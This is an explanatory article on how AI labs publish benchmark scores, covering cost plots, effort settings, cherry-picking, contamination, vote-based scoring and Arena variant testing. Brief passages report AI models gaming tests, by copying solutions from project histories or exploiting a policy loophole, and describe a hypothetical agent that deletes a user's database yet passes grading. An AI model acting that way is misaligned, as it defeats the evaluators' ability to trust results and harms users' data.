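# How Frontier AI Labs Report Benchmark Results: Score Tables, Cost Plots and What Each Hides

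## How a benchmark score is made and published

When a company releases a new AI model, it also publishes test results, most of which come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, designed to measure what a model can do. Some benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions in graduate chemistry, and others of faults to repair in real software. In Vending-Bench 2, the model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The companies that build the most capable models (frontier labs, or labs for short) gather their results in a launch report, meaning the announcement of a model and its accompanying documents.

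The results come in two formats. A score table has a row for each benchmark, a column for each model and one number per cell. A cost plot charts benchmark scores against the money, time or units of text the tester used to get them.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an article by Anthropic engineers, says that early language model tests mostly used one prompt and one response, and that tests in which a model uses software tools over many steps became common as models improved. Cost plots have become more common in launch reports since 2024.

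### From a task to a score

An imaginary coding task in the same article illustrates the whole process. A flaw in a program's login system lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The task text describes the flaw and instructs the model to fix it.

Task instructions are harder to write than they look, because they have to mention everything the scoring will check. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one particular folder, a model can write a perfect script and still fail.

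A language model on its own takes in text and images and outputs text, so it cannot open a file. To repair the login system, it needs a harness, the software that provides its instructions, tools and memory and sets its limits during a test. The harness sends the task text to the model. The model replies with a request to read a file, the harness sends back the contents, the model requests a change, and so on until the model stops or reaches a limit. The score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a better harness can raise it with no change to the model.

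The tester also has to choose an effort level, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before and while it answers. Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* lists five levels for Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at higher effort the model also reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through a task before returning to the user. On the login task, a model at low effort might only block empty passwords. At max, it might also read the surrounding code, run some tests and discover that a request with no password field gets through too.

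Each model has a default effort level, but testers often use a different one. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, runs at medium effort unless the customer changes the setting. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many labs, ran it at max. OpenAI's launch report, *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the scores in its table are "the maximum at any effort". Customers who keep the default are using a different configuration from the one used for the published score.

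All this work uses tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or a piece of one, and labs bill by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026. In a task with many steps, the model reads far more tokens than it writes, because the harness repeatedly sends it the growing record of the work. When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 on its set of benchmarks, the model read about 28 billion tokens and wrote 275 million.

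The inference budget is the tokens, money or time that a model may use on a task during a test. It is separate from effort, which is how hard the model tries. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model at low effort will still think at length about a hard enough problem, though less than it would at high effort. A hard limit on output is another setting, and a model that reaches it halfway through repairing a login system submits the unfinished repair.

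The tester then grades the result. In Anthropic's example, two small test programs try to log in, one with an empty password and one with a missing password, and both must fail. The example includes other checks for illustration, such as a second model that judges the quality of the code and a search of the security log for a record of the blocked attempt. Real coding benchmarks rely mostly on the tests. SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from reported problems in popular Python software, counts a repair only if the failing tests now pass and no other test has broken. When a task has many acceptable answers, as with a research summary, the tester may need a model or a human expert to judge the answer. A model can grade free text but can give a different verdict the next time, and human experts are slow and expensive.

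Whatever the method, a grader checks only what its rule covers. Anthropic reports that on one task of τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, its earlier model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the benchmark scored this as a failure. A grader can also pass work that did harm. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post on how to read launch reports, describes a coding agent that deletes the user's database but passes because it returns correct code.

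A model's results vary from run to run, so a careful tester repeats each task. If the model repairs the login system in four attempts out of five, it scores 0.8 on that task, and the lab publishes the average over all tasks. Other scoring rules give different numbers. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% when OpenAI allowed it four.

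A good footnote lets a reader trace most of this process. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the launch report for a July 2026 model, the footnote to one chart lists the benchmark (Frontier-Bench v0.1), who ran it (Anthropic, internally), the harness (mini-SWE-agent) and how the score was calculated (the mean over five attempts per task). It also discloses a fallback, meaning that a weaker model answers a request when a safety filter flags it. The fallback model was the older Opus 4.8, so a few of the answers behind Opus 5's score may have come from Opus 4.8.

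*Understanding AI Benchmarks* compresses the whole process into one expression:

score = f(model, settings, harness, scoring)

Changing any of the four changes the score. The post predicts that slight changes to each would completely reorder the top five on most benchmarks. No experiment supports this prediction, and "most" may be too strong, but it is plausible where the leading models are only a point or two apart.

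### One result in two formats

Take an invented benchmark of 40 repair tasks. A tester gives two models five attempts at each task, 200 attempts per model, with both at max effort. Model A succeeds 124 times and Model B 116 times. In a score table the result looks like this:

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair tasks | 62% | 58% |

Model A is better by four points, and a reader of the table learns nothing else. Now the tester repeats the exercise at the other four effort levels and notes the cost per task, which is the average amount spent on one task at stated prices:

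| Effort level | Model A, cost per task | Model A, score | Model B, cost per task | Model B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | $0.40 | 38% | $0.30 | 44% |
| medium | $0.90 | 50% | $0.60 | 53% |
| high | $1.80 | 58% | $1.10 | 57% |
| xhigh | $3.20 | 61% | $1.90 | 58% |
| max | $6.00 | 62% | $3.00 | 58% |

To make a cost plot, the tester marks each pair of numbers as a dot, with dollars along the bottom and score up the side, and joins each model's five dots with a line. Model B's line starts higher and stays above Model A's until they cross at just under $1.80 per task. Beyond that point, Model B gains almost nothing, while Model A gains another four points as its cost per task more than triples. Someone with a dollar to spend on each task should choose Model B, even though Model A has the higher score in the table.

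The cost plot took 1,000 attempts per model, compared with 200 for the table, and it covers only one benchmark. The score table for GPT-6 Astra compares six models across 40 rows and fits on a few screens. Forty cost plots would fill a long document, and few people would read them all.

Launch reports often mix the two formats or put resource use in the text. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, against 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI states that in simulations of running time, the new model needed roughly 40 minutes per task for that score and the old one roughly 75. A user waiting for the result may care more about saving 35 minutes than about the seven-point gain, but the table omits the running times.

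METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, treats every score as a function of spending. It says results are typically reported as a single score at one fixed level of spending. Whether that score is enough depends on how much it would rise with more spending.

### Who publishes results and who reads them

Labs publish the most, and they have an obvious interest in how the numbers look. Besides the announcement, they issue a system card, a long technical document on test methods, capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes tests of whether the models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, how well they attack computer systems, and how they handle requests that break the company's rules.

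The owners of a benchmark, who wrote its tasks, also publish results, and many keep a public ranking. OpenAI took the OSWorld 2.0 scores for Claude Opus 5 in its table from the benchmark's own ranking, so it did not have to test its competitor's model itself. An owner can also be a customer, such as Zapier, which sells software for automating office work and runs AutomationBench. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report AutomationBench scores.

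An independent evaluator is an organisation that runs benchmarks on models developed by others. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 on the company's combined index of nine benchmarks, along with a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44.1 minutes per task. The model ranks first of 74 for its score and last of 73 for its cost. A reader who sees only this page could form quite a different idea of the model from one who sees only Anthropic's announcement.

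Even independent evaluators are subject to the lab's safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully test Claude Fable 5 because the model refused some prompts and passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench the fallback rate was 100%, so a score published under Fable 5's name would have been a score for Opus 4.8.

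Launch reports are aimed most directly at buyers, who want to know how well a model will do on their own work, how reliably and at what price. The customer statements Anthropic published with Opus 5 give some idea of what buyers look at, though a lab naturally publishes the favourable ones. A trading firm praises better answers with about a seventh of the reasoning tokens, and Lovable, an app-building service, stresses that results vary less from run to run. Several of these customers rely on their own private tests.

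Researchers want to know whether a gain is real and where it came from, so they need the harness, the number of attempts and enough other detail to repeat the test. Investors care more about which lab is ahead and whether the lead is worth what it costs. People also bet on benchmark results at prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, and the confused comments there prompted *Understanding AI Benchmarks*.

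A regulator wants to know the most a model could do in the wrong hands, so a test at max effort is the right one, even if hardly anybody would pay for that setting in daily use. Anthropic advises users of Fable 5.2 to reserve max for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where time and tokens do not matter. A max-effort score can mislead a buyer who takes it for everyday performance.

A score can be correct and still not be the number the reader needs. The choices a lab makes before publishing a score table or a cost plot limit what the reader can conclude from it.

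## Choosing which benchmarks and results to publish

No launch report covers every benchmark, and labs often don't say why they left out a familiar one. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers are free to "selectively showcase model abilities and exclude failures". The worry is fair, but a lab can also have good reasons for leaving a benchmark out. The benchmark may have become too easy, its answers may have leaked, or many of its tasks may be faulty. It may also have little to do with what customers want, or cost too much to run. Readers can't tell from the published table whether the lab had one of these reasons or was hiding a poor result.

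### What an outsider can check

When a lab drops a benchmark, saturation is the easiest reason to confirm because it is visible in the published scores. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra score between 92.6% and 96.0%. OpenAI could have dropped the benchmark without objection, but it kept it, and Astra has the highest score. Labs don't have to treat saturated benchmarks consistently, so it is worth checking whether a lab keeps only the ones where its own model leads.

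It is harder to establish whether a benchmark's answers leaked into a model's training data. Many benchmarks take their tasks from public sources, and labs train on public text, so a model may have seen the answers before the test. Anybody with access to the model can ask it to recite a task and its solution, and if it does so word for word, it almost certainly saw them in training. But a model can also benefit from text it cannot reproduce, so a failure to recite doesn't rule out a leak.

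Readers can also check a benchmark for faulty tasks if the tasks are public. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for faults such as ambiguous instructions, missing software and wrong answer keys. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. Some of its reports are false alarms. When the researchers checked 11 of its findings on Terminal-Bench 2 by hand, they fully confirmed 8. Even so, faults are common enough that a lab could cite them against almost any benchmark it wanted to drop. Readers can ask whether the lab holds the benchmarks it keeps to the same standard.

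Outsiders can't easily refute a lab's claim that a benchmark isn't relevant to its customers, because relevance is a matter of judgement. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues give the example of the bar exam, where a good score is weak evidence that a model can do a law firm's everyday work. A lab can therefore reasonably drop the exam however well its model did. Cost can at least be measured. The same researchers cite $26,000 for running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and $40,000 for running nine benchmarks on nine models. They also cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models grows three- to eighteenfold a year. Such sums can keep a university from running a benchmark, but they are a poor excuse for a company that builds and sells the model, unless the benchmark also needs weeks of work from human graders.

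If a lab leaves out a poor result, outsiders can discover it only if somebody else runs the same benchmark on the model and publishes the score. Labs do publish some losses. In OpenAI's table, 27 of the 40 rows include a score for at least one competitor, and Astra loses five of those and ties one. Three of the losses are by 1.2 points or less. The two large ones are on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, where Astra scores 57.2% against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, and on Artificial Analysis' combined index, where it scores 61.2 against 65.7. OpenAI deserves some credit for including them. But Artificial Analysis publishes its index anyway, so omitting that score would not have hidden it, and including it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats losses that outsiders can't look up.

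### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI gave an unusually full account when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair Python software. It had created the benchmark in 2024, when engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older set and kept 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other labs to stop too.

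The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the limit lay in the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests were too strict. For example, one imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

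The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which pointed to a second problem. Its written reasoning on one of them included the approximate release in which the software gained a parameter that the hidden tests require but the task description does not. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce original repairs or task text in detail. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and the repair, including the line numbers.

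OpenAI may have had another motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since a competitor had caught up or led on it. *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, a Clauday blog post, attributes a score of 80.9% to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. OpenAI's reasons are still sound. The tasks are public, and Wang and colleagues' auditing agent independently reported major faults in both tasks that OpenAI used as examples. When they removed the faulty tasks, average performance on the benchmark rose by 9.9% and the ranking of models changed. OpenAI also implicated its own model along with the others.

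The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives a different reason for moving to a successor benchmark: saturation, meaning that models were approaching the ceiling of the earlier benchmarks. Both explanations can be true, since faulty tasks lower that ceiling.

The successor OpenAI had recommended, SWE-Bench Pro, turned out no better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lax tests that accept incomplete work explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30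 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

An outsider could have discovered much of this too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its author reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers, who did not reply.

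### GDPval's unexplained absence

Labs sometimes publish results that favor a rival. On September 25, 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, which compares models with human professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. CoinGeek reported at the time that the top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human experts in 47% of tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 38.8%. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it cited GDPval as an example of a good benchmark because experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers.

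Seven months later, the GPT-6 Astra launch report does not mention GDPval in its text or score table, and OpenAI gives no reason for the omission. The report also leaves out SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI had publicly withdrawn its support for both.

OpenAI could have left GDPval out of Astra's table for several reasons. It had called the grading "resource-intensive", and newer benchmarks of office work in the table, such as AutomationBench, may have replaced it. The best models may have beaten the experts nearly every time, so that the comparison was no longer useful. Astra may also have done worse than a competitor. An outsider could hire graders and run a similar test, but this would not reveal whether OpenAI ran GDPval on Astra, what the result was or why OpenAI left it out. A reader can look for the score in the system card, but beyond that only OpenAI can answer these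 questions.

### Benchmarks that a lab builds for itself

Eight rows in the same table are labelled "Internal", including design tasks, data science tasks and a test of how often the model hallucinates. Anthropic also uses its own benchmarks. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues mention BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that the company built and used for Claude Fable 5.

The best argument for labs building their own benchmarks is that models may have already seen the answers to public ones. OpenAI worried that its models had read about the old software vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaws dated from June to August 2026, too recent for any public benchmark to include. Astra scored 100% on the original and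 39.0% on the new version. The drop does not prove that the answers had leaked, because OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

In the same row, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 5.5%, which makes Astra look seven times as good. OpenAI says in a footnote that the 5.5% is an artifact of a 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. With that figure Astra is a little over three times as good, but readers know this only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

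People outside a lab can't inspect the tasks in its internal benchmarks, as Wang and colleagues did with public ones, or run a competitor's model on them under better conditions. OpenAI tested Claude models on four of its eight internal benchmark rows, and Astra comes first in all four. Astra may be better at those tasks, but the same pattern would appear if OpenAI had used the tests for months to decide what to improve, or had picked kinds of work that its model happens to do well. Results like these are more useful for comparing a lab's new model with its old one than for comparing two labs. GDPval and SWE-bench Verified also came from OpenAI, but it released enough of them for others to report scores and, with SWE-bench Verified, to find the faults.

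### The arithmetic of showing the best results

A lab can mislead readers even if every number it publishes is correct. Suppose it compares its model with an equally able competitor on 20 benchmarks. Chance and small quirks still produce a difference in score on each benchmark. The expected difference is zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of the differences lie between −3 and +3. The differences are also independent, meaning that the result on one benchmark doesn't help predict the result on another. The lab then publishes only the results from the 8 benchmarks on which its model did best against the competitor.

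If the differences follow a bell curve, a standard formula gives the average of the top fraction p:

average lead = SD × φ(z) / p

SD is the standard deviation, z is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. If the SD is 3 points and a lab publishes 8 benchmarks out of 20, p is 0.4, z is 0.253 and φ(z) is 0.386. A model with no advantage would then show an average lead of 3 × 0.386 / 0.4, or about 2.9 points.

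The formula is exact only for a very large number of benchmarks. For 20 the true figure is 2.8. In about 87% of cases the model leads on at least eight benchmarks, so the lab can usually fill its table with nothing but wins. The more results it shows, the less it gains:

| Benchmarks shown, out of 20 | Average lead if independent | Average lead if every pair has a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
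| 4 | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 8 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 1.0 point | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last column accounts for the correlation between real benchmarks. A model that does well on one coding benchmark tends to do well on others. Part of each difference is therefore shared by all 20 benchmarks, and the lab can't gain from that part by picking, because the discarded rows contain it too. If every pair of benchmarks has correlation ρ, the average lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Correlation also makes eight wins weaker evidence, because they may all come from one stroke of luck or one favourable test setting. A reader who counts them as eight separate confirmations will be far too confident.

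Correlation between benchmarks protects the reader less when the benchmarks come in clusters. If a lab runs four benchmarks for each of five skills, and the four for a skill always show the same difference, the lab can pick its two best skills and still publish eight rows. Its average lead is then 2.5 points, nearly as much as with 20 independent benchmarks, although these 20 provide only five separate comparisons.

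Models do seem to specialise in different kinds of task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) predicted each model's scores from a single number for its general capability. Several Claude models beat the prediction on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The paper calls this evidence weak. If the pattern is real, a table full of coding benchmarks favours Anthropic and a table full of image tasks favours Google, even when every lab runs the tests honestly.

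### Choosing among versions of a model

A lab can also choose which model's results to publish on a given benchmark. The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method then turns the votes into a score for each model.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second. The announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena's setting that corrects for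 style lowered the experimental version only to fifth place, so either the correction is incomplete or the two versions differed in more than style.

LMArena complained that Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customised the model to please human voters. In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both statements can be true, because a lab can use different models for different benchmarks without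 training on any test set.

The released Maverick was a decent model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 tracked models at the time of its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

About three weeks after the launch of Llama 4, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how much private testing companies had done on Arena. They sampled Arena votes from January to March 2025 and counted 27 private variants from Meta before the launch, or 43 including those on the separate ranking for images. Google had 10. A company could test its variants, publish the score of the one it liked best and withdraw the others.

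Any measured score is partly luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if the models are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can choose which score to publish will publish 1069. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

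How much a company gains from testing many variants is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation simply draws numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new users vote. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes the effect as an order of magnitude smaller than claimed.

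LMArena is right that new votes remove an advantage gained by luck, but they don't remove a real difference between two versions. If voters prefer one variant, they will keep preferring it, and its advantage will stay in the ranking. LMArena welcomes this because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is hard to accept fully after Llama 4, because Meta did not release the variant that voters liked best. LMArena's first reply disappointed Willison for a related reason. If vendors can enter dozens of models and retract all but one, they have an incentive to game the ranking, and the public never sees the other models' scores.

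The two sides also disagree about who could test variants privately. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy for a few preferred companies, and they found no private entries from academic labs. LMArena answers that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may enter variants, and that it tested nine for Cohere. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since most of the paper's first authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in LMArena's ranking. LMArena promised that if a company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. That rule would have applied to Meta, which tested 27 variants, but not to Google, which tested 10.

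### Looking for the effect in the scores

These cases prove that selection can mislead. They do not show how much it distorts published results in general, and Ho and colleagues made one of the few attempts to measure that. They work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study. Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

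S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

To look for gaming, the researchers divided the benchmarks into those on which at least one of eight labs had publicly reported a score and those on which none had. The unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, which left 9 reported and a matching group of 10 unreported. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. Putting the two estimates on the same scale requires a benchmark common to both, so they repeated the exercise with different common benchmarks.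 If labs train towards the benchmarks they report, or report the ones that suit them, models should look more capable on the reported group.

They did, by 0.12 units, which is about two and a half months of progress. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each common benchmark. The p-value (the share of random divisions with a gap at least as large) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the common benchmark, and averaged 0.22. All of these values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting.

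That is far from showing that there was none. The p-values can be used to estimate roughly how large an effect the test could have missed. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether gaps are counted in both directions or only one. The gap would have needed to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true effect would have needed to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten most capable models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other. If some labs had tuned their models to popular benchmarks and others had not, the order of the top ten could have changed completely, and this test would probably have missed the effect.

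The test is also poorly suited to detecting a lab that publishes only its best 8 results out of 20. Ho and colleagues labelled whole benchmarks, and they counted a benchmark as reported if any lab had ever published a score on it, even if another lab left out its own bad result. Some of the scores also come from Epoch AI's own runs, which no lab selected. The study is therefore better at detecting training towards well-known benchmarks than at detecting omissions from a launch report. Measuring those omissions would require the scores that labs obtained but did not publish.

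## Setting the test conditions

After choosing its benchmarks, a lab decides how to run them. It writes the model's instructions, chooses the tools and memory the model gets, sets the number of attempts, and decides what feedback to allow and what to do when a safety filter blocks a request. It may also alter the tasks. These choices sometimes affect the score more than a new generation of models does, and labs disclose most of them in footnotes, if at all.

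### Instructions and tools

With each task, a model usually receives general instructions that apply to every task, called a system prompt or developer message. These instructions matter most on benchmarks that grade style as well as correctness. One example is FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, which tests whether a model can solve hard coding tasks to the standard of a well-kept production codebase. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that, for this benchmark, it gave GPT-6 Astra a developer message that described the goal as "clean, mergeable code" and included advice such as avoiding unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup, reusing existing code and following the project's conventions.

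That is close to telling the model what the graders want. OpenAI says that the message resembles part of the one in Codex, its coding product, and that it did not optimise the text for the benchmark. If so, Codex customers get much the same help, and the condition is reasonable. But the footnote applies only to Astra. Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 3.9 points on one version of FrontierCode and 5.8 on the other. Without a run that omits the message, nobody can tell how much of that gain comes from the model. Even with the message, Astra scores a fraction of a point below Claude Fable 5 on both versions.

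A fair tester gives every model the same general instructions, or gives each model the ones its customers get, and publishes them in full, as OpenAI did here. Keeping test conditions fair can be expensive. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, changed its default prompt to invite models to carry information from one move to the next. The foundation explained in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that it would not retest the six models it had already measured because that would cost about $40,000. Its ranking therefore compared models tested with different prompts.

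Access to tools can change the gap between two models as well as their scores. R&D World (2026) compiled results from the labs' own documents for Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, Mythos 5 scores 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, while GPT-5.5 goes from 41.4% to 52.2%. GPT-5.5 gains about twice as much, so Mythos 5's lead shrinks from 17.6 points to 12.3. Using several agents can also raise a score. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Mythos 5 scores 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team.

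Labels such as "no tools", "with tools" or "multi-agent" show which setup each model used, and in a fair row they are the same for every model. Web search is worth checking separately because a model that can search may find the answers. ARC Prize keeps search off, partly because searches could leak its unpublished tasks, and discloses any tools it allows.

### Several attempts, or a vote

The notation pass@k means that a task counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a probability p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, then

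pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task half the time, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.5⁴, or one in 16. Its pass@4 on that task is therefore 93.75%, compared with 50% for a single attempt (pass@1).

The formula works for one task but not for a benchmark's average. On SRE-Bench, the test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt. If each task had exactly that chance, four attempts would bring the score to 96%, but OpenAI reports 68.7%. Sol evidently solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and extra attempts add little in either case. Astra's rise from 88.0% to 99.2% is more informative because it means Astra could solve nearly every task at least occasionally.

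Pass@k is a fair measure when the user can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker who tries four exploits sees which one works, and a programmer may have tests that reject incorrect fixes. But a client who receives four contracts, of which only one is sound, still needs a lawyer to identify it.

In a majority vote over k attempts, written maj@k or cons@k, the model answers k times and the tester submits the most common answer. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, so a customer could do the same at k times the price. Voting helps only if the model tends to give the right answer more often than any other. On a yes-or-no question, a vote over five independent attempts raises a 60% chance of being right to 68%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes.

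A third label, mean@k, stands for the average score over k attempts. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Anthropic's scores on FrontierCode's harder Diamond subset are mean@5. Averaging makes the estimate of single-attempt performance steadier without raising it.

Problems begin when a lab gives its own model a vote and the competitor a single attempt. In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's figure came from a single answer after five sample questions in the prompt. For Gemini, Google had the model reason through each question 32 times, and took the majority answer if enough attempts agreed. Otherwise it used the model's single most likely answer. Google's technical report included both methods for both models:

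| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts, with a vote | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra trails GPT-4 by 2.7 points in the first row and leads by 2.7 in the second. The announcement compared Gemini Ultra's second-row score with GPT-4's first-row score, which gave Gemini Ultra a lead of 3.6 points. Readers who knew what the labels "CoT@32" and "5-shot" under the two numbers meant could see the mismatch.

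In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI did something similar in a Grok 3 chart that compared models on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for school students. The bars for xAI's reasoning models stood above the bar for OpenAI's o3-mini-high only because of a lighter section on top, which showed the gain from a majority vote over 64 attempts. The bar for o3-mini-high showed only its single-attempt score, which was higher than the single-attempt scores of xAI's models. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* lists the resulting accusation that xAI had published misleading charts as one of a series of such controversies. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts itself, though those charts compared OpenAI's own models with each other.

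Feedback can help a model even more than a plain second attempt. A coding model that retries after seeing the visible tests fail is working as a programmer would, but if it sees the results of the hidden tests that determine its score, it is getting hints about the answers. Testers can also use the score to decide when to retry. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first ran every game with Claude Opus 4.8. They then used the stronger Fable 5 to rerun the games that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game. They disclose this rule, but a customer with a new puzzle has no score to consult before deciding whether to try again. A useful footnote explains who decided on a retry and what they knew.

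### Memory, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

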